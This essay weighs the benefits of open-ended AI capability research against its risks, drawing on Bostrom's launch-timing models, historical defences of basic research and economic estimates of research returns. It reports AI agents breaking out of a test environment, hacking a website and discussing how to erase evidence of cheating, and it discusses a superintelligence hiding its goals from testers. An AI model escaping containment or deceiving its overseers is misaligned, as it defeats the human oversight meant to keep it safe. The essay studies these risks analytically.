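# Whether the benefits of open-ended AI research can justify its risks

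## What the dispute is about

Open-ended capability research aims to make artificial intelligence systems more capable in general, rather than for a single application. It produced most of what the public now knows as AI, including the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which developers train on huge collections of text, images and other data and then adapt to particular tasks. Defenders of the research expect it to advance knowledge and medicine and to create wealth. Critics, including some who work in the laboratories that do it, fear that it could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. The two sides disagree about whether the expected gains can justify the risk.

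The definition leaves out safety research, meaning work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). It also leaves out work on narrow systems, which are built for one task or field. Some researchers think AI research should have more specific goals, for a reason that would hold even if the research were perfectly safe. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is such a contested idea that pursuing it makes good goals harder to choose.

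### A protein predictor and a frontier model

AlphaFold, from the company DeepMind, is a good example of a narrow system. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. By 2021 experimenters had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences, and each had taken months to years. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years. Researchers tested their methods in a contest held every two years, in which entrants predicted structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 round the system's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best entrant. A carbon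 atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. The designers built knowledge of biology and geometry into the network. For instance, it compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, and its layers adjust the estimated distances between parts of the molecule towards values that could all hold in a single solid object. Before the project began, anyone in the field could have said what would count as success and who would want it.

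Nobody could have written such a list for Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model that the company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists uses including software engineering, financial analysis, scientific research and hardware design, and also reports test scores in robotics and chart reading. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, for organisations that pass a check. Before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Mythos 5.2 also scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, so a general system can now do work close to AlphaFold's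 as one of its dozens of abilities.

A system built for a narrow field can also count as general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, classes AlphaFold 3, a successor to the 2021 system, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to related jobs, such as finding where small molecules attach. Breadth is therefore a poor test of whether research is open-ended, and the researchers' aim is a more useful one. DeepMind set out to solve a stated problem, while Anthropic set out to improve general ability. People can make at least a rough estimate of the benefits and dangers of solving a stated problem beforehand, but when the research is open-ended, both sides have to argue about uses that nobody has specified yet.

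### What people hope to gain

Some of the gain is knowledge that people value for itself, such as the black-hole results. These are unlikely to lead to a product, but someone who thinks it good to understand the universe will still count them as a benefit.

Most of the public argument concerns downstream benefits, meaning practical gains that come later from applications the research did not aim at. AlphaFold is a narrow system, but it has produced many of these. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) describes how European scientists used the system to study an immunity protein in honeybees and are now applying the results to breeding and conservation. The system also helped reveal the shape of the central protein in "bad" cholesterol, and more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the free database of its predictions. This account comes from AlphaFold's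 makers, and the heart drugs that the cholesterol work might lead to are still a hope. The same caution applies more strongly to general systems, where a model has to help with a discovery, the discovery has to yield a treatment, and the treatment has to survive trials before any patient benefits.

Another hoped-for benefit, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasizes, is protection against other dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could counter new biological weapons and help states coordinate to avoid war. The system would have to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people intend. If he is right about the protection, holding back is also dangerous, and the choice is "between different risky trajectories". A critic can accept this and still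 think that pursuing superintelligence is far riskier than holding back.

### What people fear

Much AI research is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both benefit and serious harm, and the most direct risk this creates is misuse. Software that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. Anthropic says people could misuse its Fable 5.2 to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous biological weapons, which is why it diverts many questions on those subjects to weaker models. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers had already added safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons.

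Loss of control can happen without an ill-intentioned user. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. Later events make that judgement look dated, or at least less reassuring. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, coordinated to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, some of them about how to erase the evidence of cheating. This breach of containment was well short of a permanent loss of control, but capable systems were pursuing something their makers had not authorised.

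AI can also cause social damage even when every system works as its owner wishes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the risk that power and resources become concentrated among those who own or have access to powerful AI. Job loss is another risk of this kind. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but they saw signs of weaker demand for people starting out in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment in the future.

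Solving alignment would not remove all of these risks. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, makes this point in an earlier essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Even if somebody knew how to control a superintelligence, he writes, the world would still lack institutions to stop a person, company or government from using it against everyone else. Some of these outcomes would count as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if everyone survived it. Experts' estimates of how likely these outcomes are differ enormously.

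### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI research often mix up three questions. Is the research worth its risks, counting everyone it affects? May a given laboratory do it? Should it happen now or later?

Someone can object to the AI race as a whole and still think a particular laboratory should take part. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning of a real risk that AI development could outrun human understanding and control. Most of the signatories then went back to building more powerful AI, as Thompson observes with some exasperation. They could consistently believe that the world would be better off without the race and that one careful company should stay in it as long as the others do, though that belief may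 be wrong. Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, decided that he could not take part and resigned in September 2026, accusing both Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Even if the expected gains exceed the expected losses for humanity as a whole, it does not follow that a private company may impose the gamble on billions of people who never agreed to it. Bengio compares the situation to pollution because the company collects the profit while the public carries the risk, so what is rational for the company may be bad for everyone else.

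Timing also causes confusion, because a comparison between building superintelligence today and never building it leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom starts with that comparison, then drops it for models in which safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, while people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. On his reading, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. If so, even the fiercest critics disagree with Bostrom less about whether superintelligence should ever exist than about how long to wait and how bad the odds are. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further, arguing that general intelligence may carry inherent dangers whatever its goals, and that alignment therefore cannot settle whether we should build AGI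 at all.

### Whose interests count

The answers to all three questions depend partly on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this view, a 70-year-old with heart disease whom a faster cure might save has a strong claim against delay. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what people choose. On that view, extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive because it would also prevent every later generation, and a delay that made extinction a little less likely could be worth losing a great many cures.

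Bostrom's 2003 work showed that, on the impersonal view, very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view restricted to people already alive, and mostly favours an early launch. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström (2026) calls this new focus very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. In a note to the online version of his paper, Bostrom says that he left out the impersonal analysis for reasons of length, and that other factors would matter in judging which timeline is best all things considered.

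The choice of view affects the risk cutoff, a figure that recurs in this literature. The cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still scores better than holding back in a given model. In Bostrom's simplest model, which compares only the expected remaining years of people now living, it is about 97%. This figure is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. If the same model includes future generations, extinction counts as a far greater loss and the cutoff falls.

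### Where AI stands, and four positions

As of December 2026, the best AI models can run engineering projects for days and have proved mathematical results that people had long failed to prove. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The models' abilities are still uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, none met the standard it expects of employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models averaged 65%. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the end of 2025, and the number has grown since. Use at that time ranged from over half the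 population in some countries to probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

People who accept all these facts still fall broadly into four camps. The first holds that understanding is worth pursuing even when nobody can yet name a use for it. The second emphasizes the lives that AI could save. Bostrom, who makes this case at length, compares humanity to a heart patient who may do better to accept a dangerous operation than to go on deteriorating without one. The third camp, which includes Bengio, would weigh the risks first. They answer that a catastrophe could wipe out all the promised gains, so developers should show that they can manage the danger before they proceed, even if the cure for cancer comes a bit later. The fourth would pursue useful applications and restrain harmful ones. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to prevent the development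 of AGI and superintelligence while companies go on building narrow or firmly controllable "Tool AI". He admits in the chapter *Engineering the future* that the cure for all diseases would then take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

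## The case from knowledge, even when practical use is distant

The defence of research with no known use is much older than AI. It took its modern form between the late 1930s and the early 1960s, as governments began to fund science on a large scale and wondered how far to steer it. Flexner (1939), the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the case to magazine readers in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. Bush (1945), who had run the country's wartime research, made it to the US president in *Science The Endless Frontier*. Carnegie Science, which Bush headed, still counts his report among the most consequential documents in the history of American research policy. Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, made the boldest version of the case in *The Republic of Science*, claiming that governments could stop science but never guide it.

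These writers mixed two arguments, which need different evidence and run into different trouble.

### Knowledge as an end, knowledge as a means

One argument treats knowledge as an end:

1. Understanding the world is good in itself, whatever people later do with it.
2. Inquiry that follows curiosity yields understanding that people would not otherwise get.
3. People have reason to pursue what is good in itself, as long as the costs and harms are not too great.
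4. So people have reason to pursue such inquiry even when nobody can name a use for it.

Flexner came close to defending research for its knowledge alone. He listed many practical results, but he refused to rest his case on them and pleaded for abolishing the word "use". He thought the physicists exploring the atom needed no later invention to justify their work. Polanyi believed that taxpayers felt much the same. The British public had followed new work in astronomy with interest, and he thought it a grave misjudgement to suppose that people value science only for wealth and power.

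The argument gives people a reason to inquire but does not establish how strong that reason is, so much depends on the proviso in its third premise. Someone can value an understanding of black holes enough to spend billions on it and still refuse to accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of extinction for it. If everyone died, human understanding would end too, unless machines could carry it on, which is much disputed. People who value knowledge for its own sake therefore have an additional reason to avoid catastrophe.

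The other argument treats knowledge as a means, and it starts from how little anyone can foresee:

1. Many of the most useful discoveries came from people who were not looking for the use.
2. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which inquiries will pay.
3. An authority that backs only inquiries with a visible use will therefore cut off some of the most valuable ones.
4. So society should let researchers choose problems for their scientific interest, and wait for the uses to follow.

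Flexner once asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman named Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory in 1865, Heinrich Hertz had detected radio waves in 1887 and 1888, and neither had cared whether anyone would ever use them. Bush expected medicine to keep advancing in this way, with progress against cancer or heart disease coming from discoveries in unrelated subjects.

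Polanyi wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," and used a giant jigsaw puzzle to explain why planning would fail. If an organiser shares out the pieces among helpers in separate rooms, hardly any of each helper's pieces will fit together. If the helpers work in sight of one another, each can see what the others have placed and work out what to try next. A director who told everyone where to look would limit the team to what one person can see. Like the helpers who can see one another, scientists read each other's results and choose their next problems accordingly.

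That is too strong, and some of the evidence against it comes from his allies. Bush credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time to save countless lives. Flexner admired Louis Pasteur, who started from the problems of brewers and winegrowers and developed general theory from them. Bush had written that basic research is performed "without thought of practical ends", and Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, observes that a great many people have wanted to treat this line as a definition. By that definition, Pasteur would hardly count as doing basic research. His career supports letting scientists choose their own problems, but not the idea that thinking about use spoils the work.

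### From Fermat to public-key encryption

Number theory, the study of whole numbers, is a good test of the second argument because a great mathematician, G. H. Hardy, wrote that it was useless and took comfort in that in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). Skovsmose explains in *Hardy's deep sigh* that Hardy considered "real" mathematics, such as advanced number theory, harmless and innocent because it had no useful applications. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years.

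The number theory that proved him wrong was already three centuries old. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated that if p is a prime number and a is not a multiple of p, then a raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For example, if p = 5 and a = 2, then 2⁴ is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler extended the result to division by any whole number n, as long as a and n have no common factor greater than 1. He replaced the power p − 1 with φ(n), the number of whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor greater than 1 with n. When n is the product of two different primes p and q, φ(n) is (p − 1)(q − 1).

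*A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, published by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman in February 1978, described a code built on this. Until then, two people who wanted to write in secret had generally needed to share a key first, by courier or another safe route. In the new system, the recipient publishes one key and keeps another private, and the published key does not reveal the private one.

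A small example shows how RSA encryption works. The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11, so n = 33 and φ(n) = 2 × 10 = 20. She publishes 33 and an exponent, 3. Her private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which is 1 more than 20. To send her the message 4, somebody computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Euler's theorem guarantees that the second step undoes the first. An eavesdropper who wants the private exponent needs φ(33), and the obvious way to get it is to factor 33. That is easy for 33, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, recovering them from their product is vastly harder, even though multiplying them is still easy.

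This use came 338 years after Fermat's statement, and no funding committee in 1640 or 1940 could have predicted it. But much of the delay was a wait for computers, without which the method would have had little practical use. The mathematics was developed out of curiosity, and the inventors, who were looking for exactly this kind of code, later searched it for something they could use.

### Whether basic research pays

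The weakness of stories like these is that people tell them about the successes. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and the economist Benjamin Jones tried to avoid this problem in *The dual frontier* (2017). Scientists cite the papers they build on, and patents must cite the earlier work they rest on, so the researchers could join both sets of citations into one network and trace paths through it, according to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school. The network covered 4.8 million US patents and 32 million articles. A patent that cites a paper directly is one step away from it, and a patent that cites that patent is two steps away.

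One study found that 61% of patents led back to a research article. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% led forward to a patent, and the typical distance was two to four citations. This is decent evidence that science and invention are closely connected, but much weaker evidence that a given paper made a given invention possible. The 80% figure excludes every paper that nobody cited, and in a network this dense, a chain of four citations may mean very little. *Beyond Patents*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the study as an example while questioning how heavily researchers rely on patents to measure innovation. Krieger (2024), in *Standing on the shoulders of science*, describes a rival view, popular in the technology industry, that valuable inventions come from applied engineering and from users.

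Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid citations and start from the growth of the whole economy. They imagine that a country stops all research and development for one year, then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves one year's research spending, which is a share x/y of its gross domestic product (GDP). In exchange it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so in each future year it is poorer by one year's growth, g. If people discount the future at a rate of r a year, that permanent loss is worth g/r of GDP today. The benefit of a dollar of research is therefore:

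(g / r) ÷ (x / y)

For the United States they take growth of 1.8%, research spending of 2.7% of GDP and a discount rate of 5%. That gives 0.36 ÷ 0.027, or about $13.30 for each dollar. Because the sum covers all research spending, the failures are in it along with the successes. Jones and Summers then change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
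| Discount rate of 7% | $9.50 |
| Benefits begin 20 years later | $4.90 |
| Growth also requires steadily more capital per worker, at extra cost | $4.00 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |

One conservative estimate is about $5. Research as a whole would be a bad investment only under very pessimistic assumptions.

The figure is weaker evidence about useless knowledge in particular, because only about 17% of US research spending goes to basic research, while 63% goes to developing specific products. If basic research earned the baseline return after a delay of 30 years, the most cautious delay that Jones and Summers consider for it, each dollar would still bring in about $3, which is a good return. Number theory does far worse by the same calculation. Discounted at 5% a year, a billion dollars of benefit 338 years away would have been worth about $70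 in Fermat's time. People who use number theory to argue for such research therefore have to value the knowledge for itself or discount the interests of later generations less steeply.

A government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar, which can differ from the average return. Jones and Summers think both are high, partly because people are bad at predicting what will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups were almost no help in predicting which would do well. This is some of the best evidence for the premise that nobody can tell beforehand what will pay off.

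For the dispute about AI, the most important gap in the calculation is that it leaves out catastrophes that research has made possible but that have not happened. The GDP figures already reflect wars and industrial disasters that have slowed growth. A fuller estimate would also have to subtract something for the possible catastrophes, as the economist Matt Clancy has tried to do for science.

### An instrument for every field

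Defenders of open-ended capability research also think general AI would be a tool for discovery in every field at once. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has for years described the company's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. David Klotz, a critic of this hope, states it clearly in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, where he describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", a capacity that makes it easier to acquire other capacities.

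Bush's report unintentionally supports the same conclusion. He thought the main limit on new scientific knowledge was the number of trained scientists, and he wanted scholarships to raise it. A system that could do a scientist's work would raise that limit much further. Even a small effect would be valuable. By Jones and Summers's formula, if AI raised productivity growth by a tenth of a percentage point for a single year, the gain would be worth 2% of that year's GDP, or roughly $600 billion for the United States.

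A critic can answer that AlphaFold was also an instrument of discovery, and that it needed no general ability. But its makers knew that protein shapes were worth predicting. A general system might help with problems that nobody has posed yet. Here the argument from unpredictability does favour general AI over narrow systems, because people who cannot tell which questions will matter have a reason to want a tool that works on all of them.

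However, AI research today differs in some ways from the science the older writers defended. Polanyi's argument depends on researchers seeing one another's work, and he expressly left out industrial laboratories. The companies that build frontier models keep much of what they learn secret. Bush wanted to protect basic research from pressure for quick results, but these companies must satisfy customers and investors.

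The argument that knowledge is good in itself also does not fit AI research well. Training a larger model produces a more capable system, but its makers may understand it no better than the last one. Most of the knowledge comes later, when people use the system to find things out, as with the black-hole results, and even then a proof that nobody has read may not count as knowledge. The case for AI research therefore depends mainly on what people will do with the systems, which makes it much more open to objections about harm than the case for studying prime numbers was.

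### If benefits are unpredictable, so are harms

Polanyi argued that science should be free because nobody can plan for its benefits, but the unforeseen use in his example was a weapon. In January 1945, somebody asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell on a BBC radio panel what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy at the expense of mass in accordance with Einstein's equation. Relativity was also one of the two subjects that Hardy had picked as harmless. The other was number theory, which is now used in the encryption that protects bank payments and that criminals use to lock hospitals' files for ransom.

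Flexner argued in 1939 that scientists who study explosives or chlorine are no more to blame for their use in war than for an earthquake or a flood. This is often a fair judgment of past scientists. Maxwell, for example, could not have known what radio would do. But the argument is little help to someone deciding what to do next, because training a model, unlike an earthquake, is something a laboratory decides to do.

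A better reply is that people can judge research by its overall record, even without knowing how individual projects will turn out. Even counting its harms, research has made people far richer and longer-lived, so it is reasonable to bet that the next unknown discovery will do more good than harm. This reasoning works well for most of science but badly for extinction, because people can only look back on a history they survived. They would see a history without extinction whether the risk had been tiny or they had been lucky. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a later generation can still make a discovery that this one missed.

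Polanyi's story is also flawed because he and Russell didn't know about the bomb only because the work was secret. By January 1945, thousands of people in the American bomb project knew what they were building. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb in 1905, but many physicists could by the early 1940s, so foresight had improved as the research came closer to use. AI research today looks more like the later stage. Developers already test new models for specific dangers such as biological weapons, so they cannot claim that these dangers are impossible to foresee.

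### Freedom to inquire and freedom to endanger

Some defenders would say that researchers have a right to inquire, whatever the expected gains. The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined this claim in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). His main example was research into whether some racial groups or one of the sexes are naturally less able. He traced the right to free inquiry to John Stuart Mill, who valued it because people need it to work out for themselves how to live. Kitcher argued that researchers cannot appeal to that freedom to defend research that would badly damage other people's chance to work out how to live.

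The point applies more strongly to a risk of catastrophe, because the people in danger would lose their lives and not only their standing. It also extends to people not yet born. Polanyi noted that British liberals from Jeremy Bentham to Isaiah Berlin understood liberty as doing what one likes as long as one leaves others free to do the same. He said they overlooked Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, which he thought governed British life in practice.

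Defenders can reply that every experiment carries some risk to somebody, so a rule against all endangerment would end science. They can also ask who would enforce the rule. Polanyi noted that the Soviet Union stopped genetics research for 25 years. Kitcher shared some of this worry. He thought a scientist could have a moral duty to drop a harmful line of research, but he opposed banning it by law, partly because a ban would convince many people that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth. He preferred to ask which research people from every part of society would choose after learning the facts and listening to one another.

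These replies are good reasons to set a high threshold for interference and to be careful about who sets it, but they do not show that there should be no threshold. Ethics boards already stop medical researchers from running dangerous experiments on people. Few scientists regard that as an attack on free thought, since the boards restrict what researchers do and leave them free to study the question some other way. This compromise is harder to reach with frontier AI, because much of what researchers want to know is what a more capable system would be like, and the most direct way to find out is to build one.

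### Whether general intelligence is worth having

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* uses evidence from biology to challenge an assumption both sides usually share, that general intelligence is very good to have if people can control it. In it, Klotz measures success by how long a form of life lasts. Horseshoe crabs have been around for some 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for well over 2 billion. When an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the traits that helped animals survive included a small body, a varied diet and a habit of burrowing, but not brain size. Humans needed about 290,000 years to invent farming and only 10,000 more to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz concludes that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in nature that threatens the species using it.

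The comparison is less fair than it looks because it sets one species against whole families of species, and most species of horseshoe crab are long extinct. The ancestors of humans survived the same mass extinctions as the ancestors of today's crabs. Humans also may not be the only organisms to have endangered themselves, since some geologists think that oxygen released by early cyanobacteria set off a near-global freeze. Klotz grants that survivors are a biased sample and that artificial intelligence may not behave like biological intelligence.

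Klotz finds it hardest to answer the objection that intelligence can also prevent extinction. People might deflect an asteroid, which no crab will ever do. He responds that no species has yet saved itself this way, and that humans seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to manage them. He may be right about the pace, but he is generalising from the history of a single species.

Klotz also accepts that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be worth having however long a species lasts, so he does not challenge the first premise of the argument for knowledge as an end. His evidence counts more against the common assumption that more intelligence must be good because it has served humans so well. Three hundred thousand years is a short time to judge by, and for nearly all of it people had no means of destroying themselves.

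## The case from lives saved

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, holding it back would also lead to deaths. Bostrom made this argument at length in February 2026, partly in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He points out that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades.

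Some critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because a person can stay safe by declining to play Russian roulette, but humanity would not be safe if it declined to build superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient facing a dangerous operation, who may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, as long as she doesn't wait too long.

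The comparison with heart surgery shows that refusing a risk can be fatal. But heart surgeons can tell a patient how earlier operations went, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. Other people also live on when a patient dies in surgery, while a catastrophe caused by superintelligence could leave no survivors. Because there is no record to consult, Bostrom tries a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe. He doesn't address the lack of survivors, because his models count only people who are already alive.

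### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average living person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He then supposes that superintelligence leads to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

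If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, going ahead raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 97%, a person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, an average of 42 years, which is slightly more than 40. Very few people would take that offer. Bostrom himself says few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

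The average also doesn't show who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. The model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance of extinction and to what most people would call mass murder, a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for centuries.

The general version of the model allows for other death rates and for changes in how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. An immediate launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when:

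x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, this again gives a cutoff of 97%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the cutoff is 98.6%. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, so people have 60 years left instead of 40. The cutoff is then about 33%, or 67% if life is also twice as good.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model adds the option of launching later. The risk falls from its starting level by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the old rate until the launch. A person's expected years are the years lived before the launch, plus the 1,400 that follow if the person is still alive and the launch succeeds.

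The best moment comes when one more year of safety work would save fewer lives than the year of waiting would cost. With g as the yearly fall in risk (10%, say) and r = −ln(1 − g), this happens when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

For a 10% yearly fall, the answer is about 19%. At that level another year of research would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. Another year of waiting would kill 2.5% of people, of whom a launch would have saved about four in five, so the cost is also about 2%. If the risk starts at 20%, it reaches 19% after eight months. Some of Bostrom's other results are:

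| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are shorter when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

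In these results, a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% a year. The 1,400 years then shrink to the equivalent of about 33 present years, and the 40 shrink to about 18. By his formulas, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

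Discounting can also favour haste if life after the launch is much better than life now, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. When Bostrom assumes it is twice as good, the 29-year wait disappears again. He then adds a dislike of gambling by supposing that people value a lifespan in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only about 67% more valuable. With all three adjustments, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year leads to a wait of 8.4 years, and people would still launch at about a 21% risk of extinction.

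The model also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves people an average of 40 more years to live. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean more than 500,000 deaths a day, three times the number Bostrom cites. The real rate is only about 0.75%, because so many people are young and will mostly die decades from now. If the calculation uses realistic death rates that rise as today's population ages, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 7%. The wait then grows from eight months to roughly a decade, even though success still brings everyone 1,400 years. The argument for launching within months therefore depends heavily on assuming a constant death rate.

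### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's more elaborate model splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until someone can build full AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale use. He expects safety research to go faster at the start of Phase 2 because researchers will have the system itself to study. They can test it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to help with the work. He expects progress to slow once the easiest problems are solved.

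In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year. It then falls by 5% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that. If the risk is 50% today, it will be about 39% when AGI arrives, 27% after the first four months and 20% a year later. Another five years of work would reduce it only to about 16%. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, ending just as progress slows.

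Bostrom then finds that if people could also shorten Phase 1, the best plan in the same scenario would be to build AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. The risk would be higher, but success would come five years sooner. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who accepts this strategy has reason to speed up capability research today and to slow down just before release.

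Another version of the model adds safety tests. It assumes that nobody knows the starting risk and that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A good policy is to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. When AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results. He also notes that tests like these cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

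The advice to hurry depends on a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, and Bostrom assumes the size of that burst. He argues sensibly that one will occur, since it's hard to find a system's faults before it exists. But the real system may also be harder to study than its predecessors. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or abilities, and he sees signs of such awareness in current systems. Researchers could then spend the pause collecting reassuring results from a system that was deceiving them. In that case, moving quickly through Phase 1 would have sacrificed years of safer research on weaker systems for little benefit.

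### Who gains most from speed

People's remaining years vary widely around the average of 40. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's timing formula then gives an optimal wait of about four months for a person with 10 years left and almost 13 years for a person with 60 years left. So even if everyone agreed about the risk and cared only about their own survival, older and younger people would want different launch dates.

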